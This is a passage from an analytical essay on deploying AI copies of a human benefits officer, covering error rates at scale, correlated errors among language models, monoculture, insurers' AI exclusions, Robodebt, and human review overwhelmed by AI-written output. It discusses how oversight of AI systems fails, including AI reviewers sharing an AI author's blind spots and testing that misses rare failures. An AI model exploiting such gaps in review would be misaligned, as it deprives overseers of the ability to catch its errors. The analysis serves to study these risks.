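Delay can lead to deaths in missile defense, and it also does harm in a benefits office. In ten days the imitator decides 400,000 claims and, after the second readers' corrections, gets 398,000 right. Slowing it to the officer's pace would prevent 1,998 wrong decisions but leave 399,600 people without a decision. If they need the money for rent, most would surely prefer the fast imitator.

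A fast system can also repair its mistakes fast. Once someone points out the misreading, the correction becomes part of the history *h*, and an accurate imitator decides as the officer would after the same correction. Suppose the type of claim she misreads makes up 1% of all claims and she always gets it wrong. The office has to reopen 4,000 of the imitator's files, which the imitator can redo in about 48 minutes. The officer has four files to redo at 12 minutes each, so she also needs 48 minutes. Counting wrong decisions alone therefore exaggerates the imitator's disadvantage.

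This reply holds only if someone can see the fault. During the flash crash, the exchange could react within seconds because the trouble showed up in prices and orders, which its computers already measured. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, but they couldn't complete trades (IFM, 2011). A wrong refusal of benefits looks like a correct one in the office's records, so an automatic check may not detect the error until a claimant complains. Even a visible fault has to be diagnosed correctly. Knight's staff misdiagnosed theirs, and their repair spread the problem to seven more servers.

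The other assumption is that the office can undo its decisions. Share trades are relatively easy to undo. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that American regulators began a trial of new procedures for cancelling trades after the flash crash. But nobody could undo the first shots of what Scharre, in Foreign Policy (2018), calls a "flash war". One can estimate a fault's lasting harm by multiplying the number of harmful decisions made before the stop by the share that nobody can undo.

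A wrong benefit decision is harder to undo than a share trade but easier to undo than a missile launch. The office can pay a family the money it owes them, but it can't give back a home that someone else now lives in. If 5% of wrong decisions lead to such a loss, the expected number of losses is 0.1 for the officer and 100 for the imitator. Reopening the files in 48 minutes doesn't change either figure.

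The 5% depends on how long a wrong decision stands. A family might borrow enough to get through a week without benefits, but not three months. If the error is found before the landlord acts, correcting it quickly may save the home, and a fast imitator can then help thousands of families in an afternoon. After the landlord acts, a correction comes too late for the family, however fast the machine is.

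## Many copies of one judgment

The benefits office could reach 40,000 claims a day without any increase in speed by running a thousand copies of the imitator, each taking 12 minutes per claim, as the officer does. A fault would still do as much harm before someone stopped it, because the copies together would process just as many claims. At that volume, acts so rare that nobody has seen the officer commit them would also happen regularly, and if she would misjudge something, a thousand copies can misjudge it on the same day.

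### Rare acts at high volume

If the officer has a one-in-a-million chance per claim of doing something wildly out of character, such as approving an obvious fraud, the chance that she ever does it in her career is only about 30%. Most officers like her would retire without having done it, and their colleagues would believe they never would. With the same chance per claim, the copies together do it about once every 25 working days because they handle so many more claims.

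Ordinary testing would probably miss this. A tester who checks 1,000 of the imitator's decisions has a 0.1% chance of seeing the act. As a rule of thumb, if *n* tests turn up no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 0.3%, or about 120 failures a day. Lowering this limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. Someone would have to check all three million decisions, as many as the officer would make in 341 years.

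Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to learn more from a small test. Instead of looking at one answer per question, they measure how likely the model is to give a bad answer, for example by asking the same question 100 times. They call this the question's elicitation probability. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of question *i*, and the model answers *n* questions once each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

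1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

Suppose 100 of the day's 40,000 files each have a 1% chance of leading to a disastrous approval, and the rest have none. The chance of at least one disaster that day is 63%. It is also 63% if each of the 40,000 files has a one-in-40,000 chance, although no single file then looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where the overall risk could be high even though no single question was likely to produce the bad answer.

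Their forecasts start from the worst questions in the test. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and calculate the share of questions above each score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of that share falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to questions too rare to appear in the test. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts of the overall risk from 1,000 questions were less precise, typically off by a factor of about 20. For the benefits office, an error that large could change a forecast of one disaster every 25 working days to almost one a day, or to one every two years.

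The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and the questions always came from the same source. Going from 1,000 test files to 8.8 million claims a year is a bigger jump, and applicants may change, especially those trying to cheat. Still, the office can give the imitator the same file 500 times, each time with no memory of the last, which it could never do with the officer. This can reveal a rare tendency that neither she nor her colleagues knew she had.

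### One officer or a thousand

The chance that a particular claimant gets a wrong draft is 1% with either the imitator or the officer. The imitator looks much worse when its daily errors are compared with one officer's, 400 against an average of 0.4, because it does a thousand times as much work.

For claims that need decisions anyway, the imitator should be compared with a thousand officers as good as she is, who together would also average 400 wrong drafts a day. This is true whether or not their mistakes are related, because averages add up either way. The imitator may do better than the workforce it replaces, since the office would presumably copy one of its best officers. Only new work, such as re-examining old awards, adds to the number of wrong decisions.

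A thousand officers and a thousand copies of the imitator can make the same number of mistakes on average and still distribute them very differently. This is a stronger objection to the imitator than the thousandfold increase in errors, which is no argument against it for most existing services.

### Slips and misreadings

Some of a person's mistakes are random variation. The officer might enter a wrong date on a file today and get the same file right tomorrow. Others come from a fixed bias, such as a rule she misreads every time. To separate the two, let p(x) be the probability that she gets file *x* wrong, and let *p* be the average of p(x) over all files. Then

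p(1 − p) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x)

The left side is the variance of her result on a randomly chosen file, if one counts 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. On the right, the first term is the random variation and the second is the part that depends on the file. If two copies decide the same file separately, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = variance of p(x) / (p(1 − p))

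An officer who has a 1% chance of error on every file has a ρ of 0. A second officer, who always misreads one type of claim that makes up 1% of the files and gets everything else right, has a ρ of 1. A third, who is wrong half the time on 2% of the files and never on the others, has a ρ of about 0.5. All three have an error rate of 1%, so a test that measures only the error rate can't be used to distinguish them.

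The difference matters when many people or copies face the same question at once, for example on the morning a new rule takes effect. Suppose *N* of them each decide one claim under the rule, and each has a probability *p* of being wrong. The average number of wrong decisions is Np. Adding up the *N* individual variances and the covariances between all the pairs gives a variance of

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

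With N = 1,000 and p = 1%, the two extremes are:

| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Fully shared error (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 99 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that everyone is wrong | practically zero | 1% |

When a thousand officers read the rule independently, the number who misread it is nearly always around ten. The copies get all thousand claims right 99 times in 100, and all thousand wrong the other time. Even a small correlation between errors (ρ = 0.1) raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from about 3 to about 32. Real officers aren't fully independent, since they attend the same training and read the same guidance notes, but they seldom all draw the same wrong conclusion from them.

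On an ordinary day, a shared misreading does no more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes. If a thousand claims are a random mix, about ten, give or take three, belong to the type the officer misreads. The misreading becomes dangerous when similar cases arrive together, because a factory has closed, the law has changed, or someone has told his friends which false story works. A thousand wrong letters on one day may be more than the local charities and courts can deal with. But newspapers would probably report them within a week, while ten scattered mistakes a day might go unnoticed for years.

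### Five votes from one judge

One common way to reduce errors is to ask several people and follow the majority. If five independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 0.86% of cases, because at least three judges must be wrong at once. Five copies with the same fault are wrong on the same cases, so their majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Most people fall between these extremes. Suppose a judge is always wrong on 5% of the files and makes enough random slips on the rest to bring her total error rate to 10%. A majority vote among five copies of her is wrong 5.1% of the time, because voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the fixed errors. Voting can even increase errors on some files. If she would be wrong 60% of the time on a difficult type of case, a majority of five copies is wrong 68% of the time. Having copies check each other's drafts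 is limited in the same way.

Using AI systems from different companies may not fully solve this problem, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset of 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger dataset with 349 models and more options per question, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

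Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because people judging independently can also fall for the same tempting wrong answer. None of these models imitated a particular person. But the results suggest that an office can't assume a second supplier's system will give an independent opinion. It has to measure how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

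### When everyone uses the same judgment

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants only one variety of a crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that monoculture can do harm without any such disaster, even when the shared algorithm is better than the judgments it replaces.

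In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own rankings, that both firms would rationally choose although together they would hire better people without it. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

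In an example with invented values, two firms hire in turn from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms use their own rankings, each hires someone worth 1.241 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 1.277 and its rival's drops to 1.229. The rival then does better by switching too, and both end up with 1.236, less than the 1.241 they began with. The second firm to hire now has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate ranking might have picked out a good candidate whom the algorithm had placed too low.

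The loss in this example is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight limit on the total loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. The paper leaves the question open for several other models. The effect depends on firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't arise in the benefits office, where approving one family takes nothing away from another.

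Monoculture seems more worrying when one looks at who bears the errors. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all ten reject one qualified applicant in ten billion. If they share the same errors, all ten reject one in ten. In both cases, qualified applicants receive one wrongful rejection on average.

The philosophers Creel and Hellman argue that this difference matters morally. They think that a single employer who rejects someone for a silly reason doesn't wrong him by doing so, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. But if one system, which they call an "algorithmic leviathan", makes the same silly decision for most employers, he loses access to an important part of life. They hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which the system's arbitrary reasons can't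 provide. They propose keeping several systems that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and picking one at random for each decision. An office could do something similar by imitating ten good officers instead of one.

Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of exclusion with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This 20% isn't an error rate, because all the firms had the same job description, and 20 perfect judges would have interviewed the same quarter of the applicants and excluded everyone else. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models also lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. However, Kim and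 colleagues mention Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get hired as before and those with several offers have more choice about where to work.

### What insurers are afraid of

Insurers have a financial reason to care about shared error. If 1,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of making a claim, the standard deviation of the number of claims is about 31% of the average. With 100,000 businesses it is about 3%, so a large insurer can predict its costs well. But if ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation under the variance formula stays above three times the average, however many customers the insurer adds.

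Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point when he said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not a thousand or more related claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. He was describing a failure in one widely used AI model that causes losses at many companies at once. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* gives an example closer to the benefits office. A professional's mistaken judgment affects one matter, while an AI system may repeat it across all of a company's customers before anyone notices.

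Three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard corporate policies. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced forms that let insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year and says regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that the exclusions were still spreading in November.

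A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude something. The newsletter article *The coverage gap* notes that AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. One of the people who wrote the ISO forms didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them, according to a Claims Journal article that the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) republished in July. Insurers also worry about more than correlation. Allen points to a rapid rise in lawsuits, losses that range from a few hundred dollars to $1.5 billion, and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. Some insurers do sell cover, such as Munich Re, which offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers fear shared error, but not of how large ρ is.

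### Treating like cases alike

Uniform judgment also has advantages. With a thousand officers, two people with identical files may get different answers because their files went to different officers, and neither of them would think that fair. Using copies of one officer removes the differences between officers. An accurate imitator still reproduces her own variation from one day to the next, but the office could reduce that by taking a majority vote among copies.

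A single judgment is also much easier to audit. Suppose an auditor has 500 sample files, one for each type of claim, and is looking for consistent misreadings. Testing the imitator takes 500 decisions, or a few thousand if the auditor repeats each file to allow for slips. Testing a thousand officers once on each file takes 500,000 decisions. When the auditor finds a misreading, one correction reaches all the copies, whereas a memo to a thousand officers will not change every officer's habits.

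Creel and Hellman answer the argument from consistency by arguing that people are alike or different only with respect to some purpose. If the purpose is to pay those who qualify, a rule that wrongly refuses everyone in the same position is a bad rule. A claimant gains little comfort from knowing that the office refused a thousand others for the same bad reason. If a thousand officers decided claims, she could apply again and might reach one who reads the rule correctly, whereas a second copy of the same system would probably refuse her too. But a thousand people with the same complaint can find each other and bring one case to court, which is much harder for people who were each refused because of a different mistake.

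The argument from auditing seems stronger the more auditing an office actually does. An office that checks for misreadings before it starts the copies, and keeps checking, may well end up with fewer of them than any human workforce. If it relies on the officer's good record instead, it takes on the full risk of a shared error without this benefit.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, many copies of one driverless taxi system met the same unusual situation at the same time. A power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's taxi service, stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

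Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo then paused its service in the area and had the cars pull over and park.

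Asking for help at a broken traffic light is sensible for one car, and each car did what it would have done if it had been the only one. The trouble arose because so many cars asked within hours of each other. A post from Stanford CIS, a center for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that a system that treats each vehicle as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

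This account comes from Waymo itself and omits the number of requests and the length of the delays. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the power cut, which is plausible because human drivers had no traffic lights either, although, unlike Waymo's cars, they don't stop to ask a shared office for permission.

The repair also reached every car at once. Waymo announced a fleet-wide update that alerts the cars to regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. No city could retrain its human drivers that quickly. But the update deals with a situation Waymo has now seen, and the next situation may expose a different habit that all the cars share. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a bad response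 to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

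## Review that is removed or overwhelmed

When checks can't keep up with the work, an organization can let the work wait or let it through unchecked. Waymo's cars waited for an answer, which is partly why they blocked streets. An office that has just bought a fast machine has a strong reason to let work through unchecked, because waiting would cancel out the speed it paid for.

### Drafts and decisions

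The benefits officer's good reputation comes from the decisions that leave the office, but her imitator copies her drafts. That is why dropping the second reader raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.5% to 1%, and losing a better reader would have raised it further. If a share *p* of the drafts are wrong and the reader catches a share *c* of the errors, the share of claims that end in a wrong decision is

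p × (1 − c)

Without the reader, the error rate is *p*, which is 1/(1 − c) times as high. Suppose another officer gets 5% of her drafts wrong but works with a colleague who catches 90% of the errors, so that 0.5% of the decisions she sends out are also wrong. An office that chooses whom to copy by looking at past decisions can't tell the two officers apart, yet an unchecked imitator of the first would be wrong on 1% of claims, and an unchecked imitator of the second on 5%.

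Training the machine on the letters that went out, instead of the drafts, would partly solve this, because the machine would then imitate the officer and the reader together. If it did so accurately, it would get only 0.5% of claims wrong with nobody checking. But this works only for corrections the reader could make from the file. If the reader sometimes phoned a claimant about a missing payslip, the machine could learn how such cases usually end, but not what this particular claimant would have said.

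People may also write differently when they expect a check. An officer who knows that a colleague will read her draft may guess at a doubtful point and attach a note asking the colleague to check the dates. Another might take more care, to avoid embarrassment. An accurate imitator of the first officer would also guess and attach notes, and if nobody reads the notes, the guesses go out as decisions. Telling the imitator that nobody will check its work changes the history *h* it responds to. It should then decide as she would have without a reviewer, but if her work was always reviewed, her record contains no examples of such decisions.

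### A record that depended on a safeguard

*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) gives an idea of how much a good record can depend on a safeguard. In its experiment, 20 people used a game controller to steer a simulated lunar lander across a finish line. One of the three courses was open, one had moving obstacles, and one led through a narrow passage. Each person flew every course ten times with a computer's help and ten times without, for a total of 1,200 flights.

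The computer didn't know where the pilot wanted to go. When the lander came too close to an obstacle, the computer took over the controls. Otherwise it compared the pilot's command with the one it would have given to keep the lander safe. It let the pilot's command through if the two pointed in broadly the same direction, and blocked it if they didn't.

With this safeguard, 96.0% of the flights were safe and successful, and without it 38.5% were. Someone who had watched only the assisted flights would underestimate the pilots' unaided failure rate by a factor of about 15. In the narrow passage, the ten people who flew without the safeguard first never succeeded without it. Those who had already practiced with it succeeded in 18% of their unaided flights, so the help also taught them something. Successful flights on the open course took longer with the safeguard, averaging 27 seconds instead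 of 15.5.

Broad and colleagues then trained a neural network to mimic successful flights. In the narrow passage, a network trained on the assisted flights couldn't avoid the obstacles when it flew alone, but avoided them when the safeguard stayed on. This is a weak test of an imitator without its reviewer, because Broad and colleagues show the network's flights only as plotted paths and give no success rate. The network may also have failed because it copied badly. Small errors can carry a learner into situations for which it has no examples, and the safeguard helps with that too. The pilots' own results are stronger evidence, because nothing was copied and only the safeguard changed. A perfect imitator of these pilots, flying without the safeguard, would fail about as often as they did without it.

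### Robodebt

Australia removed human checks from its national benefits system in a debt-collection scheme known as Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), describes in the overview of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), how the Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits before the scheme. The department compared the income that people had declared with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office. It then picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department could claim a debt, an officer had to read the file, contact the person and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, require the employer to give more detailed figures.

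Entitlement depended on what someone had earned in each fortnight, but employers often reported a single figure for the whole year. Officers divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the result matched their real income.

Averaging income over a year can create a false debt, as an example with invented amounts shows. A woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. Averaging her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights gives an income of $500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid $200 in each fortnight on benefits. The office claims $2,600 from her, although she owes nothing.

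Robodebt made this calculation the default. The system sent a letter asking the person to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the person gave no acceptable explanation, or confirmed the annual figure, the system averaged the income and raised a debt, with a 10% penalty. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

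The scheme also covered far more cases. The government planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers had carried out for a similar period. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, they would have taken 43 years, so the forecast savings depended on leaving the officers out. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the reviews its officers had previously done in a year. Because officers had already picked the most suspicious files, many of the new cases must have been weaker.

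The department made it hard for people to object. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. Officials should have reached the conclusion in the inquiry's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of its planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

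Some of the remaining checks were also weaker than they looked. The excerpts quote a whistleblower's complaint that officers were not allowed to compare the system's results with evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims but introduced a manual check.

### How much of Robodebt was automation

Averaging was unlawful whether a computer or a careful officer applied it, so the computer can't be blamed for all of this. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and the proposal that went to the Cabinet left averaging out. Robodebt also began without much automation. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 and lists a manual program as its first stage, in which staff used the tax data to raise debts against people who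 didn't respond.

Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by the end of 2016, within months of the scheme's full launch. Ministers defended the scheme, and the bodies that should have stopped it failed to do so for almost three more years. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging income alone couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions.

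The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal in 2015. It found serious corrupt conduct by both officials, but not by the four other people it investigated.

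The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averaged data couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. According to the excerpts in Self Employed Australia, a number of people with alleged debts under the scheme died by suicide.

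According to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, the Ombudsman found that about 20% of the people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing once they had supplied more information, which was consistent with the old manual process. The figure suggests that the computer picked out suspects about as well as the officers had, but it leaves out the wrong debts of people who never saw the letter and so couldn't clear themselves. Even if the rate was unchanged, the number of people who had to prove that they owed nothing rose with the volume, from 4,000 out of 20,000 every year to 4,000 out of 20,000 every week.

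Robodebt automated one of the officers' actions, averaging, but dropped the steps they used to decide when to average, so it did not imitate an officer. In the product formula's terms, officers had averaged after histories in which they had read the file and spoken to the person, while the system averaged after histories in which nobody had answered a letter. An accurate imitator of the old officers would have asked for the employer's figures first. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence about imitators, but good evidence about what happens when an office automates the last step of a job and treats the earlier ones as a cost. Looking ahead to more complex systems, the inquiry also warned of disasters magnified by the "speed and scale at which AI can be deployed", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

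### More drafts than anyone can read

An office can keep its second reader and still have almost no review. Careful review takes a certain amount of time per item, and Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for it as

V × L ≤ C

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the time a reviewer needs for each at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If the left side is larger, reviewers must skip some outputs or read all of them less carefully.

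Suppose the second reader can check 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. Checking the officer's 40 drafts takes the reader just over an hour and a half. The imitator produces 200 drafts in its first 2.4 minutes and 40,000 by the end of the day.

| | Officer, one reader | Imitator, one reader | Imitator, 200 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per day | 40 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
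| Share that someone reads properly | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Wrong drafts caught per day | 0.2 | 1 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions sent out per day | 0.2 | 399 | 200 |

A single reader sees about two of the day's 400 wrong drafts and catches one of them. If she instead signed all 40,000 drafts, she would have 0.72 seconds for each, enough to read about three words. Whether her signature would still make her legally responsible is a separate question.

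The manager may not notice that anything is wrong. The reader used to catch one error a week and now catches one a day, so she seems to be doing more good. She also still finds an error in 0.5% of the drafts she reads. Naito points out that an institution can respond only to the errors it detects, while the undetected ones grow with the volume. The 200 drafts she reads can still serve as a sample of the kinds of mistakes the imitator makes, even though reading them stops hardly any of those mistakes.

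The last column of the table shows that the office could solve the problem simply by hiring 199 more readers. The machine would still save labour, because a thousand officers would have needed the same 200 readers, so the office would be doing the work of 1,200 people with 200. Each reader would prevent one wrong decision a day. If 5% of wrong decisions lead to a family losing its home, each reader would save one home every 20 working days, for about a month's salary. Many people would think that worth the money, but an office that bought the machine to save as many salaries as possible might not.

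Hiring works less well where the volume keeps growing. Let *s* be the reviewers' capacity divided by their present load, and *g* the load's yearly growth rate. If capacity stays fixed, Naito's result is

years until the load exceeds capacity = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

The officer's reader can review five times as many drafts as she needs to. If the number of drafts grew by 30% a year, she would keep up for about six years, and a second reader would add only 2.6 more years. Going from 40 drafts to 40,000 in one day is equivalent to about 26 years of that growth.

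Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patents, lawsuits and scientific papers. A benefits office has some protection because the number of people who can claim is limited. Naito cites research on patent examiners that supports the idea that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. After promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid.

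### A software company that doubled its output

The best data on overwhelmed reviewers come from programming, where companies record every change and every review. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", colleagues may comment on it, and someone then merges it into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had asked engineers to use AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

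The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

These shares can be converted to rough counts. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with human comments rose from 39 to about 65, close to what we would expect from 50% more reviewers working at the same rate as before. He and colleagues found the same pattern for individuals. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount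 of careful attention to give, and most of the extra work did not receive it.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly, though it should have risen if those careful reviews had been stopping many serious mistakes. Soon after merging AI-authored changes, developers also opened bug fixes no more often than new features. These findings count against the simple view that fewer human checks mean worse results. In the formula p × (1 − c), the AI reviewers may have kept *c* up, or better drafts may have lowered *p*. Many of the old comments may also have been about style, or about explaining the code to a colleague, and had little to do with errors.

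The revert rate is a limited measure, though, as He and colleagues point out. It leaves out defects that nobody reverts, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code. If the AI reviewer shares the AI author's blind spots, it will miss the same faults. And because volume tripled while the share reverted stayed flat, the total number of reverts nearly tripled. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. That seems right, and it is still a better result than one would have expected from the review figures alone.

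Some reviewers do scrutinize AI-written code. At this company, after the mandate, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same developers, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from human programmers.

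Other studies suggest the opposite. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Such pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code were merged faster, and with less scrutiny, than even those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per line of code declined in several groups of projects. In one group of active projects, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points, but this gap was no longer consistent when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

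Some of the disagreement may come from who appears as the author. Reviewers may look harder at code under an agent's name than under a colleague's, perhaps because they assume the colleague has already checked the machine's work. If so, reviewers treat identical code differently depending on its apparent author, which is the kind of environment that Cohen and colleagues call unfair.

### Limiting what comes in

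A field that can't find enough reviewers can limit submissions instead. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, has done so twice, according to Naito. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, citing a surge in submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

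The monthly limit directly constrains a researcher who runs many copies, because even a thousand copies share that researcher's two submissions. The total can still grow as more people submit. The limit also treats careful and careless papers alike, so a productive researcher may have to hold back good work. But arXiv can apply it without using any reviewer's time.

The 2025 rule leaves the checking to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are overloaded too. Naito cites an estimate that AI fully wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

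## Acting before the results of earlier actions are known

Even an office with 200 good readers can only check a draft letter against the file, and they can't learn from the file how a hostel, a landlord or a bank will respond. Someone who works through cases one at a time often learns this along the way and changes what she does next.

Suppose the benefits officer also finds rooms for homeless families. A hostel near the office has 30 free rooms, and another across town has 300. She sends each family to the nearer hostel until its staff phone to say it is full, and then she uses the other. One week, 200 families need a room. The office gives all their files to the imitator, which writes 200 letters in under three minutes, before the hostel's staff have phoned. Every letter names the nearer hostel, because that is what the officer would write if she hadn't heard it was full, and 170 families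 arrive to find no room. She would have sent 30 families to the nearer hostel and the other 170 across town.

Batch execution means carrying out many decisions before the result of any of them is known. In the product formula, the officer makes her second decision with probability π(a₂ | h₂), where h₂ includes her first decision and its result. In a batch, the second decision has probability π(a₂ | h₁), with h₁ updated only by what is in the new file. An examiner who compares each letter with what the officer would have written from the same information finds no difference. The sequence of decisions differs from hers only if earlier results would have changed her later decisions. For most routine claims they probably wouldn't, since one family's income tells her nothing about the next family's.

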